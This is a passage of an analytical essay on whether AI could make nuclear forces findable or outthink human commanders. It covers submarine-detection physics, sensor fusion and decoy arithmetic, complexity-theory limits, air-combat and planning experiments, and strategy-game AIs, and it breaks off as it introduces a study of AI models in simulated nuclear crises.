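A steel submarine distorts the earth's magnetic field. Ordinary military magnetometers can detect a submarine that has good magnetic protection from a few hundred metres away. The most sensitive quantum devices, known as SQUIDs, can detect fields about 1,000 times weaker. Because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, this extends the range only tenfold, to a few kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran put the theoretical limit for a quantum magnetometer at about 10 kilometres.

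In 2017, Chinese researchers announced a SQUID-based magnetic detector that could reportedly find a submarine from 6 kilometres away. Detection at that range is physically possible, but the device would also have to work reliably at sea. SQUIDs can measure the magnetic fields of a human brain in a heavily shielded room. Over the ocean, the earth's field and the field of the aircraft or drone carrying the sensor both vary by far more than the submarine's signal. Groups of detectors can cancel some of this noise. Magnetometers could be valuable in a narrow passage such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, where a submarine has to come close to them.

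A fast, shallow submarine can also raise waves of 10 to 20 centimetres at the surface, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. When the same satellite scans a large area, its images are about ten times coarser, and ordinary wind waves are often much higher than the wake. Fetter and Sankaran write that a submarine moving at 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable surface waves. Wake detection is therefore more of a threat to submarines in shallow bastions than to American ones in deep water.

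Pimpale is more optimistic about detecting submarines by their wakes, the turbulence from their propellers and the warm water from their reactors' cooling systems, because he thinks AI could find faint patterns in the data. The warm water is hard to detect because it mixes with the cold water around it before reaching the surface, where sun, wind and currents cause larger temperature changes.

Lidar, which measures how long a pulse of laser light takes to return, can detect a submarine even when it isn't moving. Pimpale reports that it works down to about 200 metres in good conditions, and that China is developing a version meant to reach 500 metres. Even very clear seawater removes about 2 percent of blue-green light per metre, so an extra 300 metres each way would weaken the returning signal by a factor of more than 100,000. Clouds and sea ice also block the laser, so an attacker would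 have to wait for clear skies over every submarine at once.

Quantum lidar offers little help with this. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that it could detect a target 70 metres farther away than an ordinary lidar could at the same, extremely low power. A stronger laser would be a simpler way to gain that distance. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that quantum gravity sensors, which would detect how a submarine's mass is distributed, would have a range of a few hundred metres at best.

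Pimpale's most speculative suggestion is to detect the neutrinos that a submarine's reactor gives off. No shielding can stop these particles, but they are also very hard to detect. A recent experiment detected reactor neutrinos with only 3 kilograms of material, whereas older detectors used many tonnes, but it was about 20 metres from the core of a power station's reactor. At 20 kilometres, the flow of neutrinos from the same reactor would be a million times weaker.

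### From one sensor to a transparent ocean

To keep submarines under surveillance, a navy has to put sensors everywhere they might go. Claims that the ocean will become transparent often begin with a sensor that can detect a submarine at some distance, without addressing how many would be needed. American submarines carry missiles with a range of about 10,000 kilometres, so they can threaten Russia from anywhere in almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean.

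Fetter and Sankaran calculate what it would take to search that area with a reliable quantum sensor that had a range of 5 kilometres. A drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour would sweep a path 10 kilometres wide and cover 28,800 square kilometres a day. Scanning the whole area once a day would require about 10,000 drones constantly in the air. Underwater drones are about a tenth as fast, so the same job would take 100,000. Watching the whole area at once would require millions of floating sensors.

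Even a daily scan wouldn't track submarines continuously. By the time a drone returned to where it had found a submarine, the submarine could be anywhere in the surrounding 155,000 square kilometres. The attacker would need to send something after each submarine as soon as it was found, or follow it from port.

Following a submarine from port avoids the need to search for it, and AI would probably make underwater drones much better at following. The drones would have to steer by themselves, recognise the submarine and, if they lost contact, guess where it was going. Fetter and Sankaran think only a nuclear-powered drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. Pimpale believes engineers could develop small nuclear power sources for drones, though this might take a year or more. The submarine's owner could still lead the drone past friendly warships, a practice Soviet crews called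 "delousing", or release magnetic decoys to confuse it.

### Combining weak signals

The optimists' best reply is that nobody has to rely on one sensor. *AI and ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), an essay on an online forum, argues that finding hidden launchers means picking a signal out of noise, which machine learning does unusually well. Pimpale accepts that no single method would be enough to find submarines, but thinks AI could combine faint traces of sound, magnetism, heat and wake.

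A simple calculation shows why combining sensors could work. A sensor with a 5-kilometre range would divide the 300 million square kilometres into about 3.8 million patches. If 10 of them contained submarines, a sensor that always reacted to a submarine but also reacted to one empty patch in ten would flag about 380,000 patches, too many to be useful. If five different sensors each had that error rate and made their mistakes independently, only about 48 patches would set off all five, including the 10 with submarines.

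The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If each sensor reacted to a submarine only 80 percent of the time, all five would react to only about 3 of the 10 submarines. An AI could instead flag spots where only some of the sensors react, but that would bring back many of the false alarms. The sensors' mistakes also might not be independent, because a single storm can add noise, stir up the surface and mix warm and cold water.

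All five sensors would also have to observe the same patch of sea at nearly the same time. AI can't combine a magnetic reading with a wake if no magnetometer was within range when the wake appeared. So the optimists' plan still needs a vast number of sensors, and Pimpale considers mass production the biggest uncertainty.

The AI would also need examples to learn from, ideally recordings of enemy submarines made by several kinds of sensor in different seas, seasons and depths, along with each submarine's true position. A navy can get true positions for its own submarines, but a rival's may sound and behave differently. It has such records of a rival's submarines mainly from the times it managed to follow one, and these may over-represent submarines that are noisy or carelessly operated. If a submarine passed unnoticed, any recording of it would probably be labelled as empty ocean.

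A US Air Force experiment in 2021 showed how a program can fail when its training data differ from the real target. Engineers trained the program to recognise a missile from a slanting angle, then tested it on images of several missiles taken from almost directly above. Fetter and Sankaran report that it was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its own success rate at 90 percent. Newer models probably handle a change of angle much better, but an attacker would still need a way to check a model's confidence about enemy submarines without knowing their true positions.

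Experts disagree about who would gain more from these advances. Pimpale thinks a country with a large lead in AI could build a useful surveillance system in two to four years, faster than its rival could redesign its submarines, and could disguise part of the system as a communications network. But he also cites a 2025 study by the naval analyst Tom Stefanick, which concluded that over the next 20 years new technology would help missile submarines more than the forces hunting them.

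A rival that found out about the system might be able to respond with its existing submarines. It could run them past similar sensors to learn which signals gave them away, then order crews to travel deeper, more slowly or under ice.

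## Deception and the limits of computation

A state that knows which signals reveal its weapons can also fake those signals. Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* relies heavily on this possibility to argue that nobody can count on a computer, however powerful, to lift the fog of war.

The hope he attacks is older than the Gulf War. *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of the book in Insight Turkey, traces that hope to SAGE, an American air defence system of the 1950s that used computers to turn radar data into a single picture of the sky.

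Geist gives two reasons for doubt. First, the data may be false, and there is no way to tell from the data alone which parts to believe. Second, even when most of the data are sound, combining many uncertain reports into one picture can take more computing time than any machine can supply. These problems are independent, so a breakthrough in computing would not solve the first.

### Deciding which reports to believe

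A report of troop movements may come from an enemy agent, a faulty sensor may distort the data from a missile test, and, in Geist's example, a weather report may come from a drunk meteorologist. To use such reports, an analyst needs a theory of which ones to ignore and how far to discount the rest. Lin explains that this theory has to come from outside the data. The analyst could collect more data on each source's reliability, but would then have to judge whether those data were reliable.

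Germany faced this problem in 1944. Its agents in Britain described an army in south-east England that was preparing to land near Calais. The army was largely imaginary, and British intelligence controlled the agents. Each new report made the German picture more consistent but no more accurate. German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the Allies had landed in Normandy.

People often escape this circle by checking predictions against events. A weather forecaster soon learns which instruments to trust, because every day shows whether yesterday's forecast was right. But a navy hunting missile submarines may wait years for a confirmed sighting, and the submarines' owner has every reason to mislead it. Geist's argument therefore applies better to hidden nuclear weapons than to most other uses of AI.

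A capable AI would still make lying harder. It could notice a radio message from a place where no satellite had seen a vehicle, or two agents who made the same spelling mistake, so the liar would have to keep more sources consistent. But the liar could use AI for that too, and an absence of contradictions doesn't prove that a story is true.

### How much a second look helps

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers among 99,900 similar trucks. A detector flags 99 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the trucks. Because there are so many more trucks, it produces 99 true alarms and about 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 11 is a launcher.

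Better analysis helps a great deal when a different sensor takes a second look at every flagged vehicle. If it has the same error rates as the first sensor and its mistakes are independent, about 98 launchers and 10 trucks remain flagged, so roughly nine alarms in ten are real.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with odds. A launcher is 99 times as likely as a truck to trigger an alarm (0.99 ÷ 0.01), so each look multiplies the odds by 99:

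(100 ÷ 99,900) × 99 × 99 ≈ 9.8

After two looks, there are almost ten launchers for every truck among the flagged vehicles.

Then the owner adds 1,000 decoys built to fool both sensors. Each decoy is as likely as a launcher to trigger an alarm, so the odds that an object is a launcher rather than a decoy stay at 100 to 1,000, however many times the attacker looks.

| | Launchers flagged | Trucks flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of alarms that are launchers |
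|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, one look | 99 | 999 | 0 | 9% |
| No decoys, two looks | 98 | 10 | 0 | 91% |
| 1,000 decoys, one look | 99 | 999 | 990 | 5% |
| 1,000 decoys, two looks | 98 | 10 | 980 | 9% |
| 1,000 decoys, three looks | 97 | 0 | 970 | 9% |

With decoys present, the attacker is no better informed after two looks than after one look without them. The attacker has about 1,088 suspects instead of 108, and would need about ten times as many weapons to hit them all.

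The attacker can recover by finding a way to tell the decoys from real targets, such as by weight or engine heat. If a new sensor misidentified only 1 percent of decoys as real, about 10 of the 980 would remain after one more look. The owner would then have to build better decoys, if it knew about the new sensor.

Even without decoys, an attacker that looks twice misses about two launchers. As with the submarine sensors, it could miss fewer by acting on a single alarm, but its target list would then include nearly 2,000 trucks.

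All these numbers depend on the attacker's estimates of the error rates. If the enemy has changed its launchers since the attacker made those estimates, the real detection rate might be 50 percent instead of 99. Two looks would then find about 25, but the list of alarms would look just as convincing.

### Fog-of-war machines

A fog-of-war machine, a system of deception rather than a single device, would produce such confusion on purpose and on a large scale. Insight Turkey lists some of its parts: AI-generated images, fake radio and radar signals, false information fed to the enemy in real time, and physical objects designed to fool image-recognition software.

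Geist illustrates the idea with the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a computer called WOPR controls America's nuclear missiles. He thinks a state should worry less about building its own WOPR than about building an "Anti-WOPR" to blind and mislead the enemy's. He expects a "deception-dominant" world in which states "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents this as the main alternative to the fear that AI will make disarming strikes possible. In this view, deception would allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

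He thinks AI favours the hider because the techniques that might find a submarine are also the best tools for defeating the search. A program that recognises launchers can also be used to test disguises. The launcher's owner makes a small change to its appearance, runs the program again, and keeps the change if the program's confidence score falls. After thousands of rounds, the software may classify the launcher as a timber lorry. One kind of image generator works in much the same way, by training a program that makes fakes against another that detects them.

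However, the owner is practising against its own software, which may differ from the enemy's. Tricks that fool one image-recognition program often, but not always, fool others trained on similar data. A state without AGI might test its disguises against a much weaker program than the one its enemy uses.

Geist also describes "engineered multistability", which means arranging a situation so that the evidence supports several reasonable interpretations and the enemy can't quickly confirm or rule out any of them. A simple example is two identical covered trucks, only one of which carries a missile. A better computer can't help the enemy identify that truck if the data doesn't show any difference between the two.

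### Decoys in Ukraine and what they cost

In the summer of 2022, Ukraine set out wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. The *Washington Post* reported that within a few weeks the decoys had drawn at least 10 Russian Kalibr cruise missiles. By public estimates, each Kalibr costs at least about a million dollars. Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel company, has made fake howitzers that reportedly cost less than $1,000 each.

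In 2024 Russia began mixing decoys, cheap drones without warheads, into its raids on Ukrainian cities so that the defenders would waste ammunition on them. That November, an Associated Press investigation found that more than half of the drones Russia was sending were decoys.

Russia has also tried to fool software directly by laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many image-recognition programs had difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on it. The tyres didn't save the bombers that Ukrainian drones hit in June 2025, but human pilots steered those drones.

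The Ukrainian examples show that decoys are a cheap way to make an enemy waste weapons, but a decoy nuclear launcher would be harder to make convincing. A wooden HIMARS has to fool a drone operator for a few minutes, while a fake nuclear launcher might have to withstand years of surveillance by satellites and spies. Real launchers leave deep tracks, travel with guards and support vehicles, go back for maintenance, and exchange radio messages with headquarters. A decoy that did none of this would soon stand out, so its owner would have to pay for fake convoys too.

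Decoys also fail if the attacker tracks the real launcher continuously from its garrison, because the attacker can then ignore any fakes parked elsewhere. The owner first has to make the attacker lose track of the launcher, for example by sending it and several decoys into the same tunnel and bringing them out in an unpredictable order.

The United States once planned something similar. In the late 1970s it proposed moving 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter to be sure of hitting them. The plan would have cost tens of billions of dollars and taken up a great deal of land, and many people in both states opposed it. President Reagan cancelled it in 1981. The cancellation shows that a state may be unwilling to pay for a good hiding place even when the idea is technically simple.

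### Whether deception favours the defender

Lin agrees with Geist that nuclear states would take countermeasures as their forces became easier to find. States responded to missile defences by adding multiple warheads and decoys to their ballistic missiles. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew them lower, jammed the radar and dropped chaff, clouds of metal strips that create false echoes.

Lin adds that the defender knows its own weapons better than the attacker does. The defender can build a simulator of the attack and test many countermeasures against it, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will face. Geist expects AI to be most useful for this work.

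The attacker has secrets too. The defender can't test a decoy against a sensor it has never heard of, and an attacker that found a flaw in the decoys would keep quiet about it. If neither side knows the other's secrets, the defender's main advantage is that it can tolerate much more error. It may need only a few surviving missiles to deter an attack, whereas the attacker has to be right about nearly all of them.

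An attacker could also use a fog-of-war machine, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. A state preparing a first strike would want to hide its preparations and confuse the other side's early-warning system. That could leave the defender less time to respond, which matters most for weapons in silos and at air bases. But it would not reveal where the defender's launchers and submarines were.

Fog is also dangerous, because a government that suddenly lost track of an enemy's forces could not tell whether the enemy was protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them. Insight Turkey notes that new technology may make the strategic situation less stable as well as less clear, and criticizes the book for offering no specific policies for managing a crisis. A state could reduce the risk of being misread by keeping its launchers hidden all the time, so that hiding them didn't look like a change.

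### Why more reports can take longer to analyse

Geist's argument about computing time begins with the number of possible combinations of true and false reports. If each report is either true or false, each extra report doubles that number. Twenty reports allow about a million combinations, 50 allow about a million billion, and 300 allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. A computer a thousand times as fast could check only about ten more reports in the same time.

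A sensible program avoids checking every combination. It can deal with unrelated groups of reports separately, but reports that depend on one another are harder to handle. A launcher can't be in two valleys at once, so if two photographs taken at the same moment seem to show it in different valleys and one is right, the other must show a decoy or a different launcher. That conclusion affects how the program should interpret a third report. More data rule out some false interpretations, but they also add conditions that the remaining ones have to meet.

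Geist compares this to a nightmarish bureaucracy in which a clerk can't sign one form until the applicant has completed another. Lin notes that even if every clerk worked overtime without breaks, the process might take centuries. An answer that late would be useless to an attacker hunting launchers that move every hour.

Computer scientists study a simplified version of the problem called satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a list of conditions on statements that are each true or false, such as "report 12 is false or report 40 is true". Cook (2026) describes the task in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* as finding out whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition. In 3-SAT, each condition involves at most three statements.

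A proposed answer is quick to check but can be slow to find. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, compare this to a Sudoku puzzle. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, so a quick method for every case of it would prove that P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

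An attacker would usually want to know how likely each vehicle is to be a launcher. To estimate that, it would have to weigh all the consistent pictures against one another, which is in general at least as hard as finding one.

### Worst cases and approximate answers

Lin, who admires the book, points out that its intractability result holds only for the worst possible battlefield. Many real battlefields may be much easier. A system's designer then has to judge whether a commander will ever face a worst case. Detailed knowledge of the terrain and the enemy can help the designer decide.

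*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives examples of hard problems that people regularly solve. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, is intractable in the worst case, yet researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers routinely handle planning problems with millions of conditions.

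*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and says that complexity theory is of no practical use for judging the limits of AI. The theory's results mostly concern methods guaranteed to work on every possible input. A superintelligence facing one particular problem could exploit a regularity in it, accept a probable answer, or find a way to avoid the problem. Launcher crews that always park under the same few bridges would provide such a regularity, though they could break it by choosing their parking spots at random.

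These essays respond to a broader claim than Geist's. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to people who think that hard problems will keep AI from becoming powerful. Geist claims that computers "cannot be counted upon" to lift the fog of war, meaning that their success isn't guaranteed. An army that wants to hit more trucks doesn't need a guarantee, but a government that will lose its cities if it misses one submarine nearly does.

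The same difference affects Lin's other qualification, that an approximate answer may be good enough. Some methods guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best possible one. If an attacker's method were guaranteed to find at least half as many launchers as a perfect analysis, it would be very useful in a conventional war, but it might miss 99 of Russia's 198 mobile launchers.

The attacker would be better off with a different kind of approximation, in which the program guaranteed a list that contained every launcher but was twice as long as necessary. The attacker could then make up for the poor analysis with extra weapons, if it had enough. Decoys make this expensive, because even the shortest list certain to include every launcher would have to include every convincing decoy.

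Whichever method it uses, the guarantee holds only if the designer's assumptions about the problem are right, and the enemy will try to make them wrong. Lin warns that if the assumptions are wrong, the answer may be far from the best one.

An attacker can also avoid solving a hard problem by finding another way to get the information. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers AI unlikely to break hard mathematical limits, and more likely to find unexpected ways to invalidate the assumptions of a system that relies on them. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites the US National Security Agency, which has read protected messages without solving the mathematics behind the encryption, by tapping cables, intercepting computers in the post and planting weaknesses in software. Similarly, someone hunting launchers could bribe a mechanic to reveal which trucks are real, and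 a truthful answer would defeat a thousand decoys at once.

### Making the problem hard on purpose

An algorithm's speed in average cases helps an attacker only if the defender does not manipulate the problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of quicksort, which usually sorts data faster than merge sort, but which an adversary can force to run very slowly by choosing the input. A defender might likewise arrange its launchers, decoys and radio traffic to slow the enemy's analysis as much as possible.

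Cryptographers already create hard problems deliberately. An RSA user, for example, publishes the product of two secret primes. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the user of such a scheme must be able to generate a problem and its secret solution quickly, and that the problems users generate must be hard. A proof that no general method can solve every case is not enough, because the cases in use might all be easy.

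A launcher force would have trouble meeting that standard. A cryptographer controls every digit of the public number, while a launcher commander controls only part of what the enemy sees. Roads, bridges, fuel and weather impose patterns that make the puzzle easier to solve. Researchers have also spent decades publicly trying to break RSA, and nobody could test a secret deployment plan as thoroughly.

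In another respect, the commander has an easier task. Zhang notes that a secret can be hard to recover in full even when parts of it are easy to guess. That would be a serious weakness in a code, because half a message can reveal a great deal. A nuclear force can still work with half its positions revealed if the other half is enough to retaliate. The defender also doesn't need a problem that is hard to compute. If a decoy and a launcher look the same to every enemy sensor, the data contains nothing to distinguish them, however much computing the enemy does.

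### Where complexity theory stands in December 2026

Since Geist published his book, AI has overturned one of the main assumptions about hard problems, which had stood for decades. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the worst cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of statements, *n*. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it, and then so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent in the new algorithms' running time grows more slowly than *n*.

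Anthropic's algorithm also counts all the solutions, which is close to what an analyst would need to do to weigh every interpretation consistent with the reports. In theory, this seems to weaken Geist's argument about computing time.

OpenAI's algorithm changes very little in practice so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version does nothing cleverer than try every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 statements or conditions. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. The algorithm therefore doesn't help with any list of reports that a computer could store, although later researchers may find faster versions.

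By late November 2026, nobody had publicly proved whether P equals NP. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P differs from NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports that he lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97 to 95 percent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96 percent after the new proofs.

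A proof that P differs from NP would confirm that 3-SAT has no quick method that works in every case, but it would not show that any particular hunt for launchers was hard. A proof that P equals NP would remove the theoretical basis of Geist's argument about computing time. It might still not help an attacker because, as Basu and Sabin explain, the proof might not provide a method fast enough to use.

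They also report that Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back major results in cryptography. If so, a defender can't judge from published research what its enemy can compute. Decoys that the enemy's sensors can't distinguish from real targets would be a safer defense than a puzzle the defender only hopes is too hard. Even with a fast method for every problem in NP, an attacker couldn't pick out the 98 launchers from the 980 decoys in the earlier example without a sensor or a spy that could tell them apart.

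## Whether a machine could outthink human commanders

In the third scenario, superhuman command, a state would rely on an AI commander to defeat an opponent whose forces are just as good or more numerous. The state would not need to see everything on the battlefield.

Commanders have to react quickly, plan, predict the enemy, deceive the enemy, and judge what the war is for, and a machine may be far better at some of these tasks than at others. Researchers can test the first four separately in simulators, games and staff exercises. Judging what the war is for is harder to test because people disagree about the right answers.

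### Speed in air combat

Air combat rewards quick reactions more than almost any other kind of fighting. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

The contest suited the program. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, the only weapon was a gun, and the program could make head-on attacks that Air Force training rules forbid because real aircraft might collide.

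AI agents have since flown real jets. In September 2023 one flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16. The jets came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off during a dogfight. The Air Force has not said which side won. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an agent from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in practice engagements at longer range, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can't see.

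*Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the US Air Force is testing more F-16s that AI agents can fly. In July 2026, Frank Kendall, who rode in the X-62A in 2024 as Air Force secretary, compared machines with human operators and concluded, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*).

The agents could move from simulators to real aircraft because engineers understand the physics of flight and could correct the software between flights. The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 test flights of the X-62A. A general can't fight the same war repeatedly and correct mistakes between attempts. A faster pilot also doesn't help a commander decide where to send the aircraft.

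### Battle plans in seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force compared AI tools with human staff at planning in three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). After the first experiment, it claimed that AI had made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

In the second, the planners had to work out how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced 10 in about eight seconds, a rate 400 times as high. Major General Robert Claude said that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and subtle errors take more expertise to catch than blatant ones.

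According to an official account from Air University, the Air Force's education centre, the tools were about as accurate as the human staff, who presumably made mistakes too. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Seventy percent of one algorithm's solutions were valid. At that rate, someone would have to find about 90 invalid solutions among the 300 for each problem.

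In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British staff and tools from seven teams worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them scored 97 percent.

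In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, explained why the people had done so badly. The organisers had deliberately given them unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most knew only air operations, and one had just two years' training. The people and the software received about 20 pages of background, but only the people forgot some of it. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the data beforehand so that its software could read it.

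The 97 percent is the best machine's score, while 48 percent is typical of people working outside their specialities. The Air Force judged whether the plans were sound, not whether they would beat an enemy who was also planning. Weather entered the experiment only when the organisers announced its effects, such as an airfield closing. In the Air Force's scheme, producing such options is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Henley (2026) describes another DASH, in which a Space Force member led a mixed crew working beside software developers.

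Even with these caveats, the gain in speed is real, and it matters most when the target is moving. A missile launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 500 square kilometres after a 19-minute planning session, but within only about 1.4 square kilometres after one minute. But saving 18 minutes at headquarters makes almost no difference to an army that needs three days to reach its own front line.

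### Games with hidden information

A good plan has to work against an enemy who also has plans and secrets. Stratego, a board game that resembles a small war, tests whether a player can make such plans. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, learns an enemy piece's rank only when that piece fights, and wins by capturing the enemy's flag. A player can choose from more than 10^33 arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em poker.

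In 2022 the program DeepNash reached human expert level at Stratego and an all-time top-three rank on an online games platform, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It did not surpass the best human players, despite dozens of researchers and millions of dollars of computing. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) then introduced Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than any other player.

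Ataraxos learned by playing against itself, without human examples. One neural network learned to choose moves and estimate who was winning. Another learned to predict the hidden pieces, which was possible because the true answer was available in every practice game. During a real game, Ataraxos generates several arrangements of hidden pieces that fit the game so far, plays its candidate moves forward in each, and shifts towards the moves that do best.

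Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. He also earned money for each win or draw. A human general might hope to wear down a machine by probing for a mistake and repeating whatever worked, but that approach failed against Ataraxos.

In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 of 15 games by using a trick that another program had discovered. The Go program was far better than any human in ordinary play, but it misjudged a pattern it had rarely seen in training. An army that relied on a machine commander would have to worry about similar blind spots, especially if the enemy could obtain a copy to test.

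A superhuman player can also lose quite often when it can't see everything, because some results then depend on luck. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent for an online game in which two players expand across a map they can only partly see. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it led the public rankings for ten weeks in a row. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, losing 26 percent of its games against the first and 36 percent against the second.

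In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar outplayed 99.8 percent of ranked human players at StarCraft II, a game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Agents in an early version had each practised for up to 200 years of playing time. In 2022 Meta's Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Diplomacy players have to win people's cooperation as well as calculate moves, so the game is closer to a wartime leader's job than Stratego is.

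### What games leave out

All these games have fixed rules. Ataraxos could consider every kind of piece its opponent might have because no player can add a new kind, but in war people can introduce new weapons and methods. In June 2025, Ukraine used trucks to bring small drones close to Russian bomber bases. Before then, a Russian planning program could have calculated flawlessly without having such an attack among its options.

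Games also allow almost unlimited practice. Straka and colleagues' simulator generates more than 40 million frames a second, and every practice game ends with a clear result. Sokota and colleagues claim only that they expect their method to work for problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Flight can be simulated quickly and accurately, but a war between two nuclear powers can't, because nobody knows how soldiers, allies and leaders would behave.

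Armies practise with wargames, and *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a senior Air Force official said on 30 November 2026 that AI would transform them. Playing more games would help a machine find plans that work under many different assumptions. But if a game's designers wrongly assumed that an enemy would surrender after losing its capital, the machine could practise a million times and become more confident in a bad plan.

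The third difference is that a game's rules define winning, as capturing the flag does in Stratego. A government may want to hold a province, keep an ally, stay in power and avoid a nuclear war, and it may change its mind about which of these matters most.

### Predicting the enemy

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon describes two limits on prediction that apply to any intelligence. The simpler one is randomness. If a general chooses between several lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, no machine can know the choice before the general gives the order. Physics may determine how the coin lands, but the machine lacks the measurements to predict it.

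Suppose a general can attack along a good road or a bad one, and the defender can block only one of them. An attack on a blocked road always fails. On an open road, it succeeds 90 percent of the time if the road is good and 60 percent if it is bad. If the general always takes the good road, an enemy who notices the habit will block it and every attack will fail. Choosing the road by tossing a coin gives the general at least a 30 percent chance of success, however clever the enemy is.

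The general can do slightly better by taking the good road only 40 percent of the time, for example by drawing one of ten slips of paper, four of them marked "good". If the enemy blocks the good road, the chance of success is 0.6 × 60 percent. If the enemy blocks the bad one, it is 0.4 × 90 percent. Both come to 36 percent, so it makes no difference which road the enemy blocks. Working out the best proportions is a task for a machine, but in this example it adds only 6 percentage points to the 30 percent that any army could guarantee by tossing a coin.

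Choosing a plan at random doesn't protect it for long. Once troops start moving, drones and satellites may reveal which road they took, so randomness works best for attacks that end quickly or forces that can move unseen. It also can't help a general whose options are all bad. And people are poor at behaving randomly without an aid such as a coin, so a machine that had studied a general's past decisions might predict the next one fairly well.

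The other limit Fearon describes is complexity. He doesn't think AGI could predict whether the United States and China will go to war in 2028, or whether such a war would turn nuclear. Too many small events affect the outcome, nobody can observe most of them, and their interactions multiply with each additional day of the forecast. He compares the task to predicting next week's winning lottery number.

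A machine could offer probabilities instead, but Fearon points out that nobody could check them. We can test a daily forecast of a 20 percent chance of rain by counting the wet days over a year, but a first strike happens at most once, so its outcome couldn't show whether a predicted 20 percent chance of failure was accurate. AGI might produce a better estimate than any human staff, but the government couldn't tell whether it was better or badly misleading.

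This argument is strong for the outcomes of wars and much weaker for daily operations. A machine that predicts when supply trucks will use a road can check its forecast every evening and improve. Much of a commander's work is making short-range predictions like this, and making hundreds of them more accurately could add up to a large advantage, even if the machine could not predict how the war will end.

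### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested how well AI models predict one another in a crisis. Payne had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. OpenAI has since released the much more capable Astra models.

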